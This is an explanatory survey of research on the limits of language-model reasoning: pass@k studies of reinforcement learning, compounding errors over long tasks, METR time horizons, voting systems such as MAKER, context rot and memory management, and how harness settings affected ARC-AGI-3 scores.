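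### Whether training adds ability

The original examples contained no backtracking, but the transformer already backtracked occasionally before the retraining began. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable answers ever does more than make such rare successes common.

Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model it started from can't solve even with many attempts. In mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science and maths questions, the 32-billion-parameter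 base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

A base model with hundreds of attempts might reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read the chains behind correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They found at least one sound chain for 24 of the 25 questions the base model had solved, and for 23 of the 25 the trained model had solved. This is a small sample of fairly easy questions, but the result also held in programming, where passing every test by luck is almost impossible. Wen and colleagues, whom Wu and colleagues cite, count an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also correct, and reinforcement learning looks better by that measure.

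Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a limit. They define the support of a model on a problem x as the set of correct solutions to which the model gives a probability above zero:

supp(p) = { y : y is correct and p(y | x) > 0 }

Let q be the base model and π the model after training. Their support-preservation theorem is that supp(π) is contained in supp(q). Training can only reinforce solutions that the model samples, so the model can't learn a solution to which q assigns probability zero, however large the reward.

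But the softmax function, which turns a language model's outputs into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so the support of every such model includes every correct solution. (Some software discards unlikely tokens when sampling, but developers can turn that off.) Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and replace zero with a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, below which a solution will hardly ever turn up in training.

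The practical claim, then, is that training rarely lifts a solution from below the threshold to above it. The theorem for this case is weak because its upper bound on a rare solution's new probability is never smaller than √(2δ), where δ is the allowed KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model. Even if δ is only 0.01, the bound is at least about 14 percent, far above 1 in 10,000.

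Rare solutions can also become common indirectly. Suppose that a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. The whole solution then has a 1 in 10 billion chance of success, so training will practically never sample it. If training on easier problems that use the same steps raises each chance to 90 percent, the whole solution succeeds about 35 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for the tasks on which training did help models solve new problems. A curriculum that moves from easier problems to harder ones is an obvious way to use this mechanism, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

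The idealised theory doesn't predict the losses at large k. Under pure reweighting, every correct solution to a problem becomes more probable by the same factor, so pass@k can't fall for any k. Real training changes weights that all problems share, so progress on one problem can damage performance on another. Shared weights could also let skills learned on one problem help with another, so the losses alone don't show that training can only sharpen.

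ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, is the best-known reply. According to Wu and colleagues, Liu's team argued that earlier tests had concentrated on areas such as mathematics, where the base models might already have had too much training. Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for longer while keeping its outputs varied. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles where the base model was weak, the trained model did much better than the base model, even at large k.

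Wu and colleagues then tested that model against its base with thousands of attempts per question. The base model often gave its answers in a format that the puzzle verifier rejected, so they first made the verifier more tolerant. The results varied by puzzle:

| Puzzle | Base model, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Base model, many attempts | ProRL, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph with 20 points | 0% | 88% | 90% (4,096 attempts) | 100% |
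| Boxnet, a planning task | 2% | 10% | 35% (16,384 attempts) | 49% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 100% (1,024 attempts) | 88% |

On the paper's other benchmarks, which contained 3,404 questions, the model solved 36 questions only after the training and 163 only before it. Larger models also lost more questions than they gained, but the gap was smaller. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 8 and lost 23. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since a model that fails a question in all 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,700 on it. A later version of the paper softened the subtitle, changing the first version's claim that such training "may not" escape its origin to "may or may not".

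These experiments are fair evidence that, in small models, this training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the much larger training runs behind today's leading systems. Yue and colleagues think that more training, or training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns, might do better. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning chains, extended the range of problems it could solve.

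Greater reliability is a large gain in itself for a single inference process. A base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts is useful only to somebody who can run it thousands of times and recognise the right answer. On the graph-colouring puzzle, the base model needed thousands of attempts per question to do slightly better than the trained model did with one.

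## How errors accumulate over long tasks

Every extra step of reasoning is another chance to make a mistake. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used this idea in a short mathematical argument against language models. He let e be the probability that a new token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. If such errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, according to a slide quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. This probability shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. In posts collected on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun added that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem.

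The argument applies to steps as well as tokens. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never repairs a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The longest task it can complete half the time has about ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps if p is 99 percent, 693 if it is 99.9 percent and 6,931 if it is 99.99 percent.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent barely changes the score on a single-step test, but it makes the longest feasible task ten times as long. On this reading, every model usually fails beyond some task length, but better models of the same kind can keep increasing that length.

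### Independence and repair

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but says that its two assumptions, that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from them, need testing. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1 percent of steps but corrects nine out of ten of these mistakes. Then only 0.1 percent of steps stay wrong, and the task length at which the model succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. LeCun's formula can account for recovery if e counts only the errors that the model never corrects, but this rate may be far lower than the rate at which the model makes mistakes.

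The rate of permanent errors in reasoning models has to be very low. For a chain of 50,000 tokens to have at least an even chance of ending in the right answer, permanent errors must occur no more than about once in 72,000 tokens. In Lee's room-swapping test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got all five 1,000-swap documents right. If it had got only 99.9 percent of swaps right and never corrected its errors, it would have had less than a 1 percent chance of getting all five documents right.

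LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, as Sawtell-Rickson recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). Fridman asked whether a model's training might instead pull it back towards the truth.

When errors are not independent, the average error rate does not determine how often long tasks succeed. A model that gets 1 percent of steps wrong, independently, finishes 37 percent of 100-step tasks without a mistake. If the model instead gets 10 percent of steps wrong on a tenth of the tasks and none wrong on the rest, its average error rate is still 1 percent, but it finishes 90 percent of the tasks without a mistake. Dependence can also make results worse, for example if one mistake makes the next more likely.

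### Multiplication and puzzles

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), an early experimental study of how errors build up, represented multi-digit multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem as graphs of small calculations. The researchers checked a model's written working at each point of the graph to distinguish new mistakes from correct calculations that used a wrong earlier result. Models did well on single steps, but inherited errors spread as the graphs got deeper. GPT-4 got only 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. The researchers also trained GPT-3 on a large set of multiplications. It was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones, so they concluded that it had matched patterns rather than learned the general procedure.

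Those models predate reasoning training. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With D discs this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every one. According to *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), the models usually succeeded with up to five or six discs, and beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

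A constant error rate per move would produce a similar sudden collapse even without a limit on reasoning, because each extra disc in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves.

| Discs | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

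Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in Apple's test had the right plan but failed to carry it out, since they followed it for many moves before making a mistake. Two of Apple's other findings don't follow from the formula. The models wrote less reasoning near the problem size at which they began to fail, although they had tokens to spare, and giving them the algorithm in the prompt hardly helped.

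*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) is the best-known reply. Alex Lawsen wrote it and listed the AI model Claude Opus as his co-author. He later described it as a joke that had got out of hand, but some of its objections are sound. Apple had limited outputs to 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the list of moves for 13 discs would not fit. But the list for eight discs takes only about 2,500 tokens, so the limit can't explain failures at that size.

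The reply's second objection was to the scoring of River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of people have to cross a river without breaking rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, yet Apple counted the models' answers as failures. Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the moves for Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, and they wrote correct ones. A single inference process can write such a program but needs a tool to run it.

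*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of Apple's tests. The models could handle solvable River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs. They still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so a limit on output wasn't the whole problem. In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) gave models tools. One model then solved a puzzle it had called impossible when it could only write text, along with much larger versions. Apple's River Crossing results are therefore weak evidence about the models' reasoning, but its Tower of Hanoi results show that models of the time had a real ceiling on long, exact execution without tools.

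### Models that read their own mistakes

To study execution separately, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without written reasoning.

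All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in less than half of its attempts. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so LeCun's assumption of a constant p was too optimistic in this case.

To test whether longer text alone explained the decline, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers were all correct, accuracy was still lower than at the start, but the loss shrank as models got larger and almost disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more wrong answers into the history, and larger models were no more resistant to this. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models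 learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake.

Qwen3's reasoning versions did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them more toward correct answers and less toward continuing a pattern. Another possible reason is that the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they worked out each turn afresh. Deleting earlier turns also helped models without reasoning, but telling models to check their own answers solved only part of the problem.

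In another experiment, models received many words at once and had to give the total in a single answer. None of the models that answered directly, including the 670-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, could handle more than six words. For reasoning models, the largest number of words they could total correctly at least 80 percent of the time was 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 2,176 for GPT-5. If errors were independent, these results would mean about one unrepaired error in 540 steps for Gemini and one in 9,800 for GPT-5. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in the error rate per step would then let GPT-5 complete a task about 18 times as long.

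Addition is easy to do in parallel, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model doesn't need to carry out 2,176 dependent steps to get the total. They also found self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, but they describe these findings as observations about current models, not as properties of transformers in general.

### Time horizons

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps, so METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures task length in human working time. People with relevant skills first complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records their times. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the system's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The system's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time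 on tasks that take a person two hours, though the system may finish them much faster or slower.

METR tests agents, which are models in a scaffold that lets them run code and use other tools. Their horizons therefore don't measure a single inference process, since an agent can run its own program and find a mistake that the model would have missed when rereading its text. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* instead measures OpenAI's flagship model answering without any chain of thought. It puts the 50 percent horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, on a different set of tasks that the model had nearly saturated.

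METR's figures for agents have risen quickly. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table, though a later correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, because METR considered longer estimates unreliable with its existing tasks.

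The trend is better established than the individual values. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis. It could still be biased if the human testers on the harder tasks were stronger.

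Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans also add different amounts of difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

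It is also unclear how far the results carry over to ordinary work, because METR's original tasks all had answers that software could score. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks, and that the gap between those horizons and the forecasts is growing. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse where the work needed judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

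### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that METR's data looked much like LeCun's formula with human minutes in place of tokens. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing, called the hazard rate, for each minute the task would take a person. If the hazard rate is constant, the 50 percent horizon works like a radioactive half-life, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of finishing two days' work.

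The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. The 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), and the 99 percent horizon about one seventieth of it. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

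The people METR tested did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks lasting an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. People may be better at repairing mistakes, but Ord pointed out that mixing people of different ability would produce the same pattern.

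In February 2026 Ord dropped his assumption of a constant hazard, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ), where t is the length of the task and λ sets the overall scale. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* concluded that agents do better on very long tasks than he had predicted and worse on very short ones. The 99 percent horizon is still very uncertain, because the Weibull curve puts it at a twentieth of what METR's own type of curve implies, and both curves fit the data about equally well.

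This conclusion has a serious problem, which Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate falls from 100 to 75 percent over the first 10 minutes of task length, but only from 47 to 44 percent between 100 and 200 minutes. The hazard seems to decline, although it is constant within every task, because the agent fails most high-hazard tasks early, which leaves mainly low-hazard ones.

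Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind can't rule out a constant or even a rising hazard within tasks, and proposes using repeated runs of the same task instead. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice on a 30-minute task is just as likely as succeeding once on a 60-minute task of the same kind. If the hazard rises, two successes on the short task are more likely than one on the long task, because the hazard is higher in the second half of the long task.

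In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a declining hazard. The older data suggested a rising hazard for its five leading models, but in the newer data the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The method also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one, which can't be confirmed from METR's data. The paper is unreviewed, and Zhao, its only author, left much of the mathematics to AI assistants, though he says he checked it himself. The paper gives good reason to doubt that agents become less error-prone as a task goes on, but much weaker reason to believe that they become more so.

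### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues assumed that a model would keep making errors, and built a system called MAKER to correct them from outside the model. MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, and gave it no tools.

MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the new position, and ordinary software passes that position to the next call. Each prompt contains at most one earlier move, so the model has no long history of mistakes to imitate.

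For each move, the software asks the same question repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose that there are only two candidate answers and that each vote is right with probability p. Any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead has a mirror image, with right and wrong exchanged, that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The first sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p / (1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The vote therefore picks the right answer with probability

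pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

Raising this probability to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution. With p = 0.99, a few extra votes increase that chance from almost zero to nearly one.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of an error on one move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
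| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

In the actual run, the model's error rate was closer to 1 in 1,000, so a lead of three votes was enough. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, which keeps the cost of longer tasks manageable. This depends on splitting the task into very small pieces. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, the votes would be for entire sequences, and two attempts would rarely agree on a correct one. By the paper's formula, the cost at p = 0.99 would be more than 10,000 times as high.

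Meyerson and colleagues present their result as something a single agent could not have achieved. One obstacle for a single inference process is its token budget, since the list of moves alone would take about ten million tokens. Voting might also work less well within a single process. If the model wrote out each move several times, each attempt would follow the earlier ones in the same text, and the model might repeat a mistake instead of starting afresh.

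The researchers gave the system its strategy, decided what counted as one step and specified what information each call needed. They did this to test execution separately from planning. Most projects have no known list of steps, and a mistake in dividing up the work would affect every call, even with careful voting on each one. In a preliminary experiment, models divided up long multiplications themselves, and the researchers call the results promising. Large software projects usually rely on tests instead of votes. Agents with less strictly defined roles can also amplify one another's errors.

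Voting also requires errors to be fairly independent. If the model gets a particular move right only 40 percent of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60 percent, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the wrong move 77 percent of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes this worse. One wrong move among a million would ruin the solution. In two runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice, but the full task contained some moves that were unusually hard for no apparent reason, including one that took 18 rounds of voting.

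To make shared errors rarer, the software discarded replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because both problems tended to accompany confused reasoning. Without this filter, the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than chance would predict. The Tower of Hanoi is a favourable case because every move applies the same simple rule. If all copies of a model shared a misunderstanding of a task, more votes would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

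## Limits of the context window and ways of managing memory

MAKER could work almost without memory because the position of the discs and a fixed strategy determine the next move. Most long tasks require more memory. A programmer who finds a bug in the afternoon may need to remember a warning from that morning, and a model can use the warning only if it is still in the context window.

Text outside the context window has no effect on what a model writes, and models tend to use the text inside it less reliably as the window fills up. Developers can make the window larger, and some models have accepted a million tokens since early 2024, but the drop in reliability means that the extra space may be less useful than it seems.

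### Decline inside the window

The second limit is often called context rot, after Chroma's *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025). Chroma makes a database for retrieving text, so it benefits if people distrust long prompts, but the experiments were careful. *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, on variations of a test called needle in a haystack. In the standard version, the tester hides a sentence (the needle) in a long text and asks the model a question that the sentence answers.

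Models get nearly perfect scores on the usual needle-in-a-haystack test, but the question and the needle share words, so the task is close to a keyword search. Hong and colleagues varied how closely the needle matched the question. They then added irrelevant text while keeping each question and needle the same, so that longer prompts did not also contain harder questions. In short prompts, the better models found even the loosely matching needles. Accuracy fell with length in all the experiments, and it fell faster when the needle matched the question less closely.

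Distractors, which are sentences that resemble the right answer but are wrong, made the decline worse. In one test, the model had to find the best writing advice from a college classmate, which was to write every week. One distractor was that a college professor had recommended writing every day. A single distractor reduced accuracy, four reduced it further, and the effect grew with the length of the prompt. Claude models often replied that they could find no answer, while GPT models were more likely to give a wrong answer confidently.

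Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) suggest in *Recursive Language Models* that the useful length of a context window depends on how the work a task requires grows with the length of the text. They tested GPT-5, whose window holds 272,000 tokens, on prompts of about 8,000 to a million tokens. Its performance held up well when it had to find one item. Performance declined at shorter lengths when the answer depended on nearly every line, and at still shorter lengths when it depended on nearly every pair of lines.

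The evidence for 2026 models is less direct and suggests a smaller decline. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that a fuller window "can slightly impair performance". But newer models don't always improve at long-context reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra was worse at it than the model it replaced.

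*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much text an agent could keep in its window while it played puzzle games. GPT-5.5 did worse as the limit fell from 244,000 tokens to 64,000. Kimi K3, an open model, lost more than five percentage points when the limit was cut from a million tokens to 100,000. In these games, then, the benefit of the additional history outweighed any harm from its length.

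### Truncation, compaction, notes and retrieval

Fox and colleagues distinguish information in the context window, which the model can use directly, from information it can reach only through tools. Every method of managing memory requires choosing what to store and what to bring back into the window, and each can lose information, such as a warning from earlier in the day, in a different way.

Truncation is the simplest way to manage memory. When the window is full, the scaffold deletes the oldest messages. This takes no extra computation, but it can delete an important message, such as a warning, because it selects messages only by age.

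In compaction, a model summarises the older part of the text, and the work continues from the summary. The summary will probably omit a warning if the model doesn't recognise its importance at the time. Later rounds summarise the earlier summary, so they can't recover the omitted warning.

A model can also write notes to a file, which keeps their exact wording however long the task lasts. But it still has to choose what to write down and remember to check the notes later. It also has to manage the files, which took 59 percent of GPT-5.5's tool calls in the puzzle games when its only other memory was its context window.

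Retrieval avoids the choice of what to store. The scaffold keeps everything, searches it when the model sends a query, and pastes the best matches into the window. However, the search can miss relevant text, because a warning about a "stale cache" may share no words with a bug report about a wrong price. Retrieval also brings back only a few passages, which doesn't help with a question such as how many of 5,000 customer messages are complaints.

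### Querying the prompt with code

Zhang and colleagues proposed keeping the prompt out of the window altogether. Their system, a recursive language model or RLM, works like this:

1. The scaffold stores the whole prompt as a variable in a Python session that keeps its variables from one step to the next.
2. The main model receives only a short description of the prompt, such as its length and its first few words.
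3. The model writes code that can search the prompt, cut it into pieces and send any piece to another model call along with a question.
4. The scaffold runs the code and stores the results in variables. It shows the main model only a short part of whatever the code printed.
5. These steps repeat until the model stores its answer in a variable named Final, which the scaffold returns to the user.

To find the cause of the afternoon's bug, an RLM could cut the day's record into 200 pieces and write a short loop that asks a fresh model call whether each piece contains a possible explanation. Models in earlier systems could also delegate work, but they had to write out each request themselves. An RLM's answer can be longer than the window, since code can assemble it from stored pieces.

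The main model still has its own context window. If each step adds at most c tokens to a window of K tokens, the model can take about K/c steps. At 2,000 tokens per step, GPT-5's window would allow 136 steps, though each could start thousands of other calls.

The researchers tested the system on four main tasks. CodeQA consists of multiple-choice questions about large code repositories. BrowseComp-Plus asks questions that require facts from several documents in a set of 1,000. OOLONG gives the model a long list of questions without category labels, and the model has to work out each question's category and combine the results. OOLONG-Pairs asks for all pairs of entries that meet a given condition. The scores for GPT-5 are percentages.

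| Method | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of prompt in tokens | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 6 to 11 million | 131,000 | 32,000 |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with keyword retrieval | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the prompt in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
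| RLM without further model calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM with one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM with up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 alone scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus because the documents did not fit into its context window. On that task and on CodeQA, an ordinary coding agent that could search the prompt as a file did slightly better than the recursive language model (RLM) with one level of calls. Most of the gain on these two tasks therefore comes from storing the text outside the window and searching it with code, and little comes from recursion.

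Further model calls mattered more on OOLONG, where the task depends on what each entry means. In runs with another model, Qwen3-Coder, the version without such calls had to guess the categories from keywords. The most striking result was on OOLONG-Pairs, where GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 percent even though the prompts filled only about an eighth of its context window.

That failure probably has more to do with the amount of work than with memory. A list of 1,000 entries contains 499,500 pairs. Once a model has labelled the entries, a program can quickly go through all the pairs, but a model working alone would have to go through them in writing. This looks like a ceiling under a budget for a single inference process, as with the 300-digit primality test.

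The comparison with compaction is not quite fair. To save money, the researchers had GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, write the summaries, while the RLM used GPT-5-mini for its additional calls. The paper mentions no such substitution for Qwen3-Coder, and with that model the RLM limited to one level of calls scored only 4 to 7 points higher than compaction on the first three tasks. Compaction works when most of the text is dispensable. Almost none of it is dispensable in OOLONG-Pairs, where the RLM scored 23.1 percent and compaction scored 0.3 percent.

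RLMs were not especially expensive. On BrowseComp-Plus, the one-level version cost an average of 99 cents per question, while having GPT-5-mini read all the documents would have cost between $1.50 and $2.75. But on OOLONG, where answers depend on the whole text, it cost 43 cents, compared with 14 cents for GPT-5 alone. A few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average.

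Recursion loses information in a different way. Each call sees only the text it received, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes how only the call's answer goes back to the calling model. A call asked about errors may leave out a strange date that the main model would have recognised as important. The scaffold in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) also cuts off printed output after about 20,000 characters and instructs the model to send longer passages to other calls instead.

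The results also depend on how the main model divides the task. On LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems with interdependent parts, working as an RLM raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 percent. Its chess score rose from 36.6 to 93.0 percent, but its mathematics score fell from 26.0 to 5.6 percent. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6 percent and the mathematics score recovered to 32.0 percent. Deeper recursion can also harm weaker models. Qwen3-Coder made many syntax errors, and its score on OOLONG dropped from 48 to 26 percent when it could use a second level of calls.

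### ARC-AGI-3 and the discarded reasoning

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides the clearest case of memory settings changing a model's score. It consists of small games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. Twenty-five games are public, and the foundation keeps a "semi-private" set for official scores.

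The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level, Fox and colleagues give the formula

S = min((h / a)², 1.15),

where a is the player's number of actions and h is a typical number for people who completed the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as people do gets 25 percent for the level. Later levels count more, and unfinished levels count as zero. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed many levels or that it finished them slowly, and a model that forgets what it has learned is likely to do both.

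The best models initially did very poorly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent on the semi-private set. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent later that month.

OpenAI then investigated Sol's low score, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports two problems with the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, which is only enough for about 40 boards at one character per cell.

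OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One retained the private reasoning from earlier actions, and the other replaced truncation with compaction. Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. The context limit stayed roughly the same, so the improvement came from using the available context better.

OpenAI ran this test itself and had an interest in a higher score. It doesn't report separate scores for the two settings, so their individual effects are unknown. It also trains its models with retained reasoning, so some of the gain may come from testing Sol under the conditions it was trained for. Sol's 38.3 percent can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, because Sol's score is from the public games and Opus 5's is from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet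 Sol had scored higher on them than on the semi-private games in the official scaffold.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface and lets them choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for retaining reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private set at six levels of reasoning effort, which is how much reasoning the model is set to do before it acts.

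| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

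With its memory intact, Astra hardly needed the extra reasoning. It scored 96.7 percent with reasoning effort set to none, well above its best result in the Standard harness. A model that does little or no private reasoning has little of it to retain, so most of the difference between 35.2 and 96.7 percent probably comes from a better record of the game, although Astra may also have reasoned in its visible text.

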